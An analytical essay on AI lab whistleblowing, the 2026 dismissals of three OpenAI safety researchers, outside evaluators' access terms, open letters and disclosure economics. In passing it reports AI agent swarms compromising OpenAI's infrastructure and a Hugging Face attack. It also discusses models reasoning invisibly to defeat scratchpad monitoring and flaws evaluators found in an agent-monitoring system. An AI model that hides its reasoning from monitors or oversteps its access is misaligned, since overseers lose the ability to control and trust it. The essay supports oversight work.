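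Korbak says nobody told him which messages were at fault or gave him anything in writing. He believes OpenAI dismissed him for his warnings about monitoring, as he wrote in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, but expected it not to, "because our firing was pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The lack of written reasons is weaker evidence of a pretext than Balesni suggests, because American employers often follow their lawyers' advice not to give any.

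Koch and his co-authors point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI, but the leak inquiry could also explain the date, and a company trying to look open would be unlikely to choose that week for dismissals.

### The letter and OpenAI's answer

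On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. It made three requests:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to end those partnerships.
2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
3. It should continue to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

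The letter also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", but none of these requests would have given the three their jobs back.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces in full. They wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decisions were related to safety concerns and said OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising them. They agreed with the letter that monitoring required an industry-wide commitment, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

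An employer can have good reasons for saying so little, such as protecting the privacy of former staff, avoiding a defamation suit, or, if the breach involved a secret, not wanting to say anything that might reveal more of it. But saying little also helps a company with a weak case, because nobody can rebut an accusation of an unspecified breach. The note's wording also lets readers imagine something much worse than disappearing messages. OpenAI was more specific with Aschenbrenner in 2024, and thezvi observes that his account of its reasons made the company look worse.

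### Why researchers talk across company lines

A lab that gives up a more powerful design on its own may lose customers to a rival that uses it. Labs therefore have a reason to agree on limits, and someone has to find out what each would accept. Balesni was doing such "cross-company work", according to the letter, and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). An outsider like Greenblatt is useful because he can discuss a draft with people at several labs without working for a competitor.

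Official contact between companies goes through managers and lawyers, who may take weeks to approve a document. Researchers often know each other from earlier jobs or joint papers and can send a private message in a minute. Private messages also let them test an idea before their employer has to take a position on it.

Korbak defends disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They protect secrets if somebody later steals a phone, but they also destroy the evidence that an innocent employee would need. If Korbak and Balesni had kept all their messages, OpenAI could have pointed to the offending passages, or the researchers could have shown there were none.

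The phone inspections may discourage people who have never written to Greenblatt from reporting concerns. An employee might use the same phone to contact a lawyer, a journalist or the state attorney general, and an investigator looking for a leaked design could come across a legally protected report. A lab that needs to inspect private phones could have an outside lawyer search them for specified material and leave everything else unread.

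### What a lab may fairly keep secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for a model's architecture, or internal design. A large model is an enormous file, so security staff can watch for someone moving it. But an engineer might be able to explain a design idea in a few sentences, and a competitor could then use it without copying any files. The lab may have spent a great deal on failed experiments before it found the idea.

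Even honest outside evaluators can leak information too. They work with several labs, and some later take jobs at one. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. In August METR reported two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believed that nobody had obtained sensitive information.

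However, the architecture can also determine how dangerous a model is. If a new design lets a model reason without writing anything down, an evaluator who doesn't know this may trust a scratchpad that shows only a fraction of the reasoning. Reuters' sources describe such disputes, in which evaluators need certain facts to assess risk and labs regard those same facts as crucial intellectual property (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

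Evaluators often wouldn't need the full design. They could learn what share of a model's reasoning appears in readable text, and whether that share has fallen since the previous model, without learning how the engineers achieved it. A lab could also let one or two evaluators inspect the design on its premises and publish only whether it makes monitoring harder. Rivals would still learn that a different approach works, which is valuable in itself. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, because the public can't judge a lab's promise to keep models readable without knowing whether the lab has kept it.

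On this view, OpenAI would have been entitled to discipline someone for describing an unreleased design to Greenblatt. It would have had a much weaker case against someone who told him only that labs should not build models that reason invisibly, because Greenblatt had already written that.

### How vague boundaries deter authorised contact

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The researchers made a similar claim in their letter. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the dismissals would have a chilling effect on any dissent. These claims all come from people who have left, and the three who were dismissed have an obvious interest in showing that their dismissals did harm. But frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm this under their own names.

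The fear would be rational even for people willing to follow every rule. Suppose an engineer's job includes answering 100 questions a year from METR. If each answer carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that her employer will later call it a breach and dismiss her, her chance of dismissal that year is about 9.5 percent. If she would lose the same $4.4 million in salary and equity as the employee in the earlier example, her expected loss is about $420,000. She gains nothing by being helpful, so she will start replying that she can't discuss that. METR would then learn less, even though its formal access had not changed.

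OpenAI's research leaders promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but an employee can't tell in advance which mistakes the company will consider good-faith. A page of rules would help her more. It could state whom she may talk to, what she may discuss, which messaging apps she may use, and whom to ask when she is unsure. The company could also promise in it not to punish anyone for a disclosure that this person approved. Such rules might stop some useful conversations, but employees would know in advance which conversations were not allowed.

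### The terms on which labs admit evaluators

Formal access is fairly new. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had tried informal evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but did not yet have formal arrangements. By February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving METR access to their most capable internal models and the raw chains of thought for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

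For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR staff and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. OpenAI could redact the results, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond the removals noted in the text. A LessWrong commenter still refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could also punish unwelcome findings by limiting future access. METR is better placed than the corporate auditors who lost clients after exposing fraud, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but it can't investigate a lab that refuses it access.

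On 12 September Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, calling employee-like access "a great idea". The table compares OpenAI's summer pilot with what the two companies have arranged since those pledges.

| | OpenAI pilot, July to August | Anthropic, announced 15 October | OpenAI agreements, 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
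| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Resources chosen for each agreed assessment |
| Limits | OpenAI's devices, which never left the building | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Short projects, no access to Slack, limited contact with staff |
| Publication | A broad summary, subject to redaction | No veto, but narrow redactions | Varies by evaluator, subject to redaction |
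| May evaluators discuss redactions? | No | Yes, including whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

In the summer pilot, the evaluators tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents and gave the company a 61-page report, but outsiders got only the summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers therefore can't judge how much the redacted findings mattered.

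Anthropic's terms are considerably better for evaluators. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), its staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, except about the three excluded subjects. Employees can remember this rule, and they need a reason to withhold information rather than the usual permission to share it. METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal the contents, so Anthropic would find it hard to quietly suppress an embarrassing but harmless finding.

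Only METR has these terms. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication, although a source said Anthropic had become more open during the talks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat generous to Anthropic, since a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

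Excluding architecture also leaves a serious gap, given Balesni and Korbak's concerns. METR might notice that a model's scratchpad had become less informative but be unable to find out why. Readers of its reports can judge how much this matters only if METR states when the exclusion stopped it from reaching a conclusion.

OpenAI's November agreements cover narrower questions. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own alignment tests and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will share its work mainly with OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement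 with four firms*).

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that these projects could be valuable but fall well short of what Altman promised. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader study. The company presents the agreements as a first phase and as part of its commitments under the White House accord, so it may still extend them. The three dismissed researchers think the company is retreating from the September promise. Balesni says that in his last week he asked colleagues why OpenAI was still haggling over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised so much more, and that nobody had a good answer.

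Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it can also put insiders at risk. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test, and Apollo can't find a document that proves it, asking OpenAI to confirm the claim would reveal that one of a small number of people had mentioned it. METR had proposed in October that labs allow private interviews with staff, which would offer more protection if evaluators could also keep the subject of an interview from the lab.

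### Documents that would settle the dispute

In late November, thezvi could still describe the grounds for the dismissals only as some form of inappropriate information sharing. OpenAI holds most of the missing evidence.

| Document | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules on outside contact and messaging apps in September 2026 | Whether the use of Signal broke a rule that staff knew about |
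| Korbak's instructions for working with METR, and Balesni's permission to talk to Greenblatt | Whether either exceeded his authority |
| Balesni's internal proposal and the version he gave Greenblatt | Whether he removed the company's secrets |
| Slack messages and any surviving Signal messages | What they actually told outsiders |
| Wang's request to lose her email access, the access logs and her report of the mistake | Whether her account of the email is accurate |
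| The investigators' findings, and managers' messages about the decision | What the further "breach of trust" was, and whether anyone mentioned the researchers' safety views |

Proof of a breach would not by itself show that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for it. Investigators also questioned other employees. The researchers' explanation would become much more plausible if some of those employees had used Signal in the same way, had never criticised the company's designs, and kept their jobs. If OpenAI had dismissed uncontroversial staff for similar breaches in the past, that would make its own explanation much more plausible.

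A court might obtain some of these records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on an "internal culture" that puts growth before safety, and accused the company of obstructing his inquiries. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). But the case is about OpenAI's control of its AI agents, so the court may never examine the reasons for the three dismissals.

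OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute sooner by letting an outside lawyer, accepted by both sides, read the confidential material and publish a short finding on each person. Wang's case would be the easiest place to start. If she consented, OpenAI could release her request to IT and the dates she opened the executive's email, neither of which would reveal how it designs its models.

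## Resignations, testimony and joint letters

Some insiders have criticised AI labs under their own names and either kept their jobs or left by choice. Most still owe the lab confidentiality, so they tend to offer opinions about facts that are already public. Their statements can show legislators how worried experts are, but rarely give investigators anything to look for.

### The Right to Warn letter

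On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that governments had little oversight of AI companies, so employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

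The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" disclosed no new incident. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Only one of the five current employees, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, although the company had dropped its non-disparagement clauses 13 days earlier.

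According to Engadget, OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would continue to engage with governments and civil society. The signatories had asked for much more. The table compares their four principles with what the labs did later.

| What the signatories asked of companies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Don't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity | OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped the bans from their standard agreements but have said less about equity |
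| Offer a verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous hotlines, which lead to their own staff |
| Let staff raise concerns in public if they protect trade secrets | Common in practice at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Don't punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct; Google says it protects such staff |

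The signatories deserve little credit for the first change, since OpenAI had promised it before they published. The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would in effect decide when the other routes had failed.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026 and posted his letter to colleagues on X. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't say which actions he meant, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He might have been describing a broken promise by Anthropic or the ordinary compromises of working at a large company.

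Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI two days later and explained why in a New York Times essay. She had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising strategy and worried that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. Her criticism was also a judgement, but it concerned a particular product, so OpenAI could respond to it and outsiders could look at the advertisements themselves.

Both gave up their jobs, though Entrepreneur mentions no loss of equity. Neither resignation had an obvious effect on company policy.

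### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI acknowledged its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance too fast for people to understand or control. Because competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

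This was a request to make a slowdown possible, not to begin one, but news reports soon confused the two. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow development.

The letter had more than 1,100 signatures on its first day and later reached 1,386. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab. Anthropic said it supported the petition, and OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment.

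Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore about as safe for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as signing an open letter can be. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatures were anonymous in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the first day.

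Signatories hid their names more often when their employer had not endorsed the letter. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter asking their employers to join Anthropic in refusing Pentagon demands to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures.

| Letter | Signatories | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
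| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 | 46 percent |
| The Pentagon letter, February 2026 | over 450 | about 50 percent |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | 24 percent |

These letters differ in too many ways for a comparison to measure fear precisely. But the drop to 24 percent is what one would expect if a chief executive's signature makes other people more willing to sign.

The July list also suggests that at least some of the earlier letter's named signatories could still work at a leading lab two years after signing it. The list includes Nanda, still at Google, and a Daniel M. Ziegler at Anthropic, presumably the former OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter under that name.

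### Did 8 to 10 percent of lab staff sign?

Andrew Trask compared the names on the open letter's website with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 4 percent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined had signed. The share was 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind, so an estimate of 8 to 10 percent is too high for the labs as a whole. Zvi reproduces Trask's count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

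Even with later signatures included, and even if all 1,386 signatories worked at those three labs, they would make up only about 5 percent of the 26,259 employees in Trask's count. LinkedIn numbers are rough, and the Google figure compares signatories from across Google with a headcount that seems to cover only DeepMind. But 8 percent would be right only if Trask's total were nearly twice the actual number of employees.

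The estimate might be about right for researchers and engineers alone, if they make up around half of the staff, but the signatories also include a recruiter and several salespeople. It is certainly about right for Anthropic. Neither version shows what the other 90 percent think, because some may never have seen the letter and others may disagree with it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On X he wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was "acting responsibly". Fortune (2026) reported that his statement received more than 150 million views within two days.

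Coxon also wrote that senior people sounded calmer in the press than they did in private. This was the closest his posts came to revealing a new fact, and two research leads still at Anthropic supported his account that evening. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that systems far more capable than people do what people intend. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

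The next day Coxon said in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead labs to do so in future. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls him a whistleblower, but by Near and Miceli's definition he was closer to a dissenter, because he objected to the race itself and revealed no hidden breach.

Before he left, Jacob Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety job. He decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* He faced Hirschman's choice between voice and exit, but he became much more vocal after he left.

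By leaving, Coxon gave up his job and his first Anthropic equity, which would have vested two months later. At the median rate for the company's engineers, half a year of equity would be worth roughly $120,000 to $160,000, though a pre-training researcher may well get more. That is much less than Kokotajlo had risked at OpenAI. It may still have been a painful time to leave, because Anthropic listed its shares in November, about when Coxon's would have vested. He kept his OpenAI equity, and Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity.

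Politicians reacted within a day. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the posts "highly concerning". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called them "exhibit number 739" for passing a bill to require kill switches, which suggests that he already supported one. Cruz and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were both already working on AI legislation, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) goes further and credits Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the debate behind the same bill.

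So far the attention has not produced a federal law. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026), the White House accord was still voluntary and Democrats were likely to struggle to pass binding rules.

### What testimony adds

A witness at a hearing can give more detail than a post allows, and legislators can ask about what is missing. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that there had been several rogue swarms of AI agents, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure. METR had been allowed to investigate only one of them. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so he was interpreting these events as an outside expert.

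He also suggested a way to check the labs' promises. If OpenAI and Anthropic really slowed down, the trend in their progress towards automated AI research would bend downwards. He proposed that they cut the share of their computing power used for AI research and development from about half to, for example, 10 percent. Senators could ask the companies for data on both the trend and the share, so this is more useful to them than another estimate of the chance of extinction.

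Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. He told members that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet" and that kill switches might help in the short term but probably wouldn't be enough. His testimony added little to his posts, and the hearing mattered more for who else attended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives only after the council speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit still didn't appear, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena against it.

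One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities of both parties in Washington might support whistleblower protections for AI staff. Neither the bill nor such protections would help someone in Coxon's position much, because he reported no violation and his employer didn't punish him.

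### Open communication norms

Hubinger and Marks wrote about their employer's failings while still working there, which would be remarkable in most industries. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that "largely freewheeling policies" let staff at the leading labs boast, attack rivals and give their views on the AI race. She attributes this openness to the labs' origins as research groups and to the bargaining power of researchers who are hard to replace.

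Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta publicly signed the July letter, and some added comments criticising the race in their own words. Zvi noticed that xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence. The signatures alone don't show whether its staff were afraid to sign or fewer of them agreed with the letter.

The posts vary more than the headlines suggest. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now half wished it were harder. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Another OpenAI employee signed the letter but stressed that they did not want AI development to stop.

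Outsiders can compare such remarks with a lab's stated plan. OpenAI has said that humans should remain in control of AI development, as one of its employees, Jason Wolfe, recalled when he signed. In September Dan Selsam, who works on making OpenAI's models more capable, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and said he struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations. Without revealing any secrets, he raised the question of what control means when the people in charge barely read the code, though one researcher's habits don't prove that OpenAI has lost control.

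Statements by Amodei and Hubinger of Anthropic allow a similar comparison. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Hubinger wrote the same month that it was happening faster than Anthropic had expected and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling the result. NDTV included his qualification that he considered the risk from present models low.

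NDTV printed his remarks under the heading "Anthropic's Response", although he had said the probability was his personal view. Companies have fair reason to worry about this kind of confusion, and asking staff to label personal opinions would prevent most of it.

Staff can criticise only the plans they know about. In autumn 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin complains that the secrecy made it hard for insiders or outsiders to object. After the text leaked and people criticised it online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state law. The norm is also informal, and OpenAI's October dismissals may have left its staff less sure how far the norm extends.

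### Do labs listen because they fear losing talent?

Wiblin argues that criticism from staff works partly because companies fear their employees will decide the company is the bad guy, which would make hiring and retention harder. The fear is plausible, since the most sought-after researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep top talent.

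The threat of a mass departure has also put pressure on OpenAI. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Unlike the 3.3 percent who signed the July letter, who made no threats, these employees made up about 90 percent of the company. They were also supporting their chief executive, whose removal endangered the value of their equity.

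Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence that resignations influence labs than its timing suggests. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later, and Altman quickly agreed with him, but state legislators had already appealed to the labs (New York State Assembly, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work |
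| 28 July | Staff publish the pacing letter, which Amodei signs; Altman says "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" |
| 29 July | Altman says he has discussed the need to slow down with White House officials |
| 4 September | The state legislators urge labs to work together on pacing; researchers reveal the German wiki incident |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns; Hubinger and Marks support him |
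| 9–10 September | Members of Congress call for new rules |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay and promises to embed outside evaluators; Altman agrees |
| 30 September | Kokotajlo tells senators that the labs haven't meaningfully paced anything yet |

Altman had endorsed pacing six weeks before Coxon left, and Amodei had signed the letter, so the resignation can't explain why they held that view. At most it explains the timing of the essay or the new promise about evaluators. Pressure from legislators and the embarrassment of the hacking incidents could explain both just as well. Even if Coxon did prompt the essay, he may have done so by alarming Congress, without affecting recruitment.

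Critics say Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that would favour them as the dominant companies. Curi's sources say executives now see some regulation as inevitable and have turned to shaping it.

Smaller decisions offer better evidence of staff influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI towards supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged the internal debate but said the company ultimately based its policy on what it saw in its own technology. The dropped donation is the most persuasive case because the researchers' complaint was specific, though a company might have other reasons to avoid political spending five weeks before an election.

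A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. This is useful testimony from someone who disliked the result, but a frustrated negotiator may exaggerate the influence of the people in the way. The labs could use their own records to test whether researchers had that much influence. Managers would know if many candidates had cited safety when turning down offers after the Hugging Face incident, or if valued researchers had threatened to leave.

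### How far to trust a signed warning

Axios called the September warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". That is fair for Sharma's letter and for much of what Coxon wrote. Confidentiality explains only part of the vagueness, since Hitzig was able to name a product. Vague wording also helps organisers collect signatures. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares complained that the July signatories had played down the danger, and compared them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse but talk only about better commutes. Zvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought fewer people would have signed a blunter letter. If so, a signature shows agreement only with the mildest reading of the text.

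Some of the warnings are specific enough that people will be able to look back and judge whether the insiders who gave them knew something. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo gives about a 50 percent chance that labs will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Neither forecast can guide a decision today as well as a disclosed test result could.

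The bias towards drama is harder to answer. Far more people saw Coxon's claim about extinction than his remark that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, although the remark is better evidence about the company. By October, Curi was writing that Coxon had "publicly blasted" Anthropic's safety practices. Employees who are fairly content with their lab also have little reason to post about it, and few journalists would quote them if they did. Anyone who relies on an insider's viral post should therefore look for the interviews that followed.

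Another suspicion is that warnings about all-powerful AI serve as advertising. This applies most to the July letter, because OpenAI helped word it and many signatories held equity. It applies less to Hubinger's post, since few companies would choose to advertise that they have no plan for controlling their most important future product. Cal Newport read the post as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, a reaction that a marketing department would be unlikely to want. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing more to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held OpenAI equity at the time, so his later pledge to donate strengthens that answer.

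Coxon could also afford to leave, but many people could not. Wealth affects which concerns the public hears, though it doesn't make a warning false. A contractor, a junior tester or an engineer on a sponsored visa may see problems that well-paid researchers miss, and a norm that lets famous researchers post freely does little to help these workers. An anonymous survey would reach more of them. It could also test Marks's claim that senior staff worry most. The July signatures can't test that claim because the organisers seem to have focused on recruiting senior people.

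## Public questions: what asking has drawn out

Questioning a lab on the record requires much less sacrifice than resigning from one, and nobody inside the lab has to take a risk. But a lab can usually refuse to answer, so the usefulness of a question depends a lot on what people can infer from the lab's silence.

### Why silence should be bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, others can infer almost everything that a silent party is withholding. Suppose somebody asks every AI lab how serious its worst accident of the year was, on a scale from 0 (trivial) to 1 (catastrophic), with every value equally likely. Answering costs nothing, and a lab can refuse to answer, but it can't lie because anyone can check what it says.

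If no lab answered, the public would assume an average severity of 0.5 for each of them. Every lab with a milder accident would then answer. Only labs above 0.5 would still be silent, so the public would assume 0.75 for those. Labs between 0.5 and 0.75 would then want to answer too, which would raise the assumption about the rest to 0.875, and so on until every lab had answered except perhaps the very worst, for which answering makes no difference. Economists call this unravelling.

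In practice, a lab that answers has to gather records and have lawyers read the draft, and rivals may learn something useful from the answer. Suppose that answering hurts a lab as much as adding c to its severity score would. If labs below some threshold t answer and the others don't, the public assumes that silent labs have an average severity of (1 + t)/2. A lab at the threshold does equally well either way, so t + c = (1 + t)/2, which gives t = 1 − 2c. With c = 0.1, labs below 0.8 answer, and the public assumes an average severity of 0.9 for the rest. If c is 0.5 or more, no lab answers, and the public learns nothing from silence.

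Real labs often stay silent without anyone concluding the worst, partly because outsiders can't check many of the answers. If labs could claim a severity of 0.1 whatever the truth, they all would, and a refusal would look no worse than a reply. Answers about motives and intentions can almost never be checked.

A lab may also not know the answer, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out about firms in general in 1985. Suppose a quarter of labs don't know how bad their worst accident was and can't prove that they don't know. Even if answering is free, labs whose worst accident had a severity above about 0.67 can hide among them by staying silent. Half of the silent labs know something bad and half know nothing, and the public can only assume a severity of 0.67 for all of them. Ignorance also helps a lab legally, because no court can make a company hand over records it never kept.

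Legal risk raises the cost of answering, and raises it more for severe accidents. A lab that expects a lawsuit may follow its lawyers' advice to say nothing, and innocent companies get the same advice. Finally, most people aren't paying attention. If half the public assumes that a silent lab is average, the threshold in the example with c = 0.1 falls from 0.8 to about 0.53, so nearly half of all labs are better off staying silent.

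### A simple request to every lab

The table shows the main questions that outsiders have put to labs since 2025 and what they got.

| Who asked | What they wanted | What came back | Time to first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI's campaign, July 2025 | Published whistleblowing policies | One policy from Anthropic; a cease-and-desist letter from an unnamed company | Over four months |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Tick-box answers about whistleblowing | Answers from OpenAI and xAI; Zhipu AI declined | Not public |
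| 29 House Democrats, August 2026 | 23 answers from OpenAI, and its logs | A partial reply, no logs | 21 days |
| 22 House Democrats, August 2026 | Similar answers from Anthropic, and its logs | A partial reply, no logs | At most 23 days |
| California's attorney general, September 2026 | Information on OpenAI's security incidents, by subpoena | A count of incidents, but few details by the state's account | Under seven weeks |
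| Critics of Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | An explanation of the leaked text | A defence and promised changes | Two days |
| 20 House Democrats, October 2026 | 11 sets of answers from OpenAI | No reported reply | Deadline of 15 days |

The AI Whistleblower Initiative campaigned for every lab to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. More than 30 organisations and experts supported the campaign, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, according to its *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). OpenAI was then the only leading lab that had published its policy.

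This request fits the 1981 model unusually well. A lab knows whether it has a policy and can easily publish it, and anyone can check the lab's website for it. Labs with decent policies should therefore have published them quickly, making the others look bad. In practice, Anthropic published one of its policies that December, and OpenAI released a longer version of its own in January. The Information ran the news under a headline about OpenAI outdoing Anthropic and suggested that other companies might feel pressure to follow. Unravelling should begin this way, but it stopped there, probably because few customers or job applicants were paying attention. SB 53 may also have done more than the campaign to prompt the two labs.

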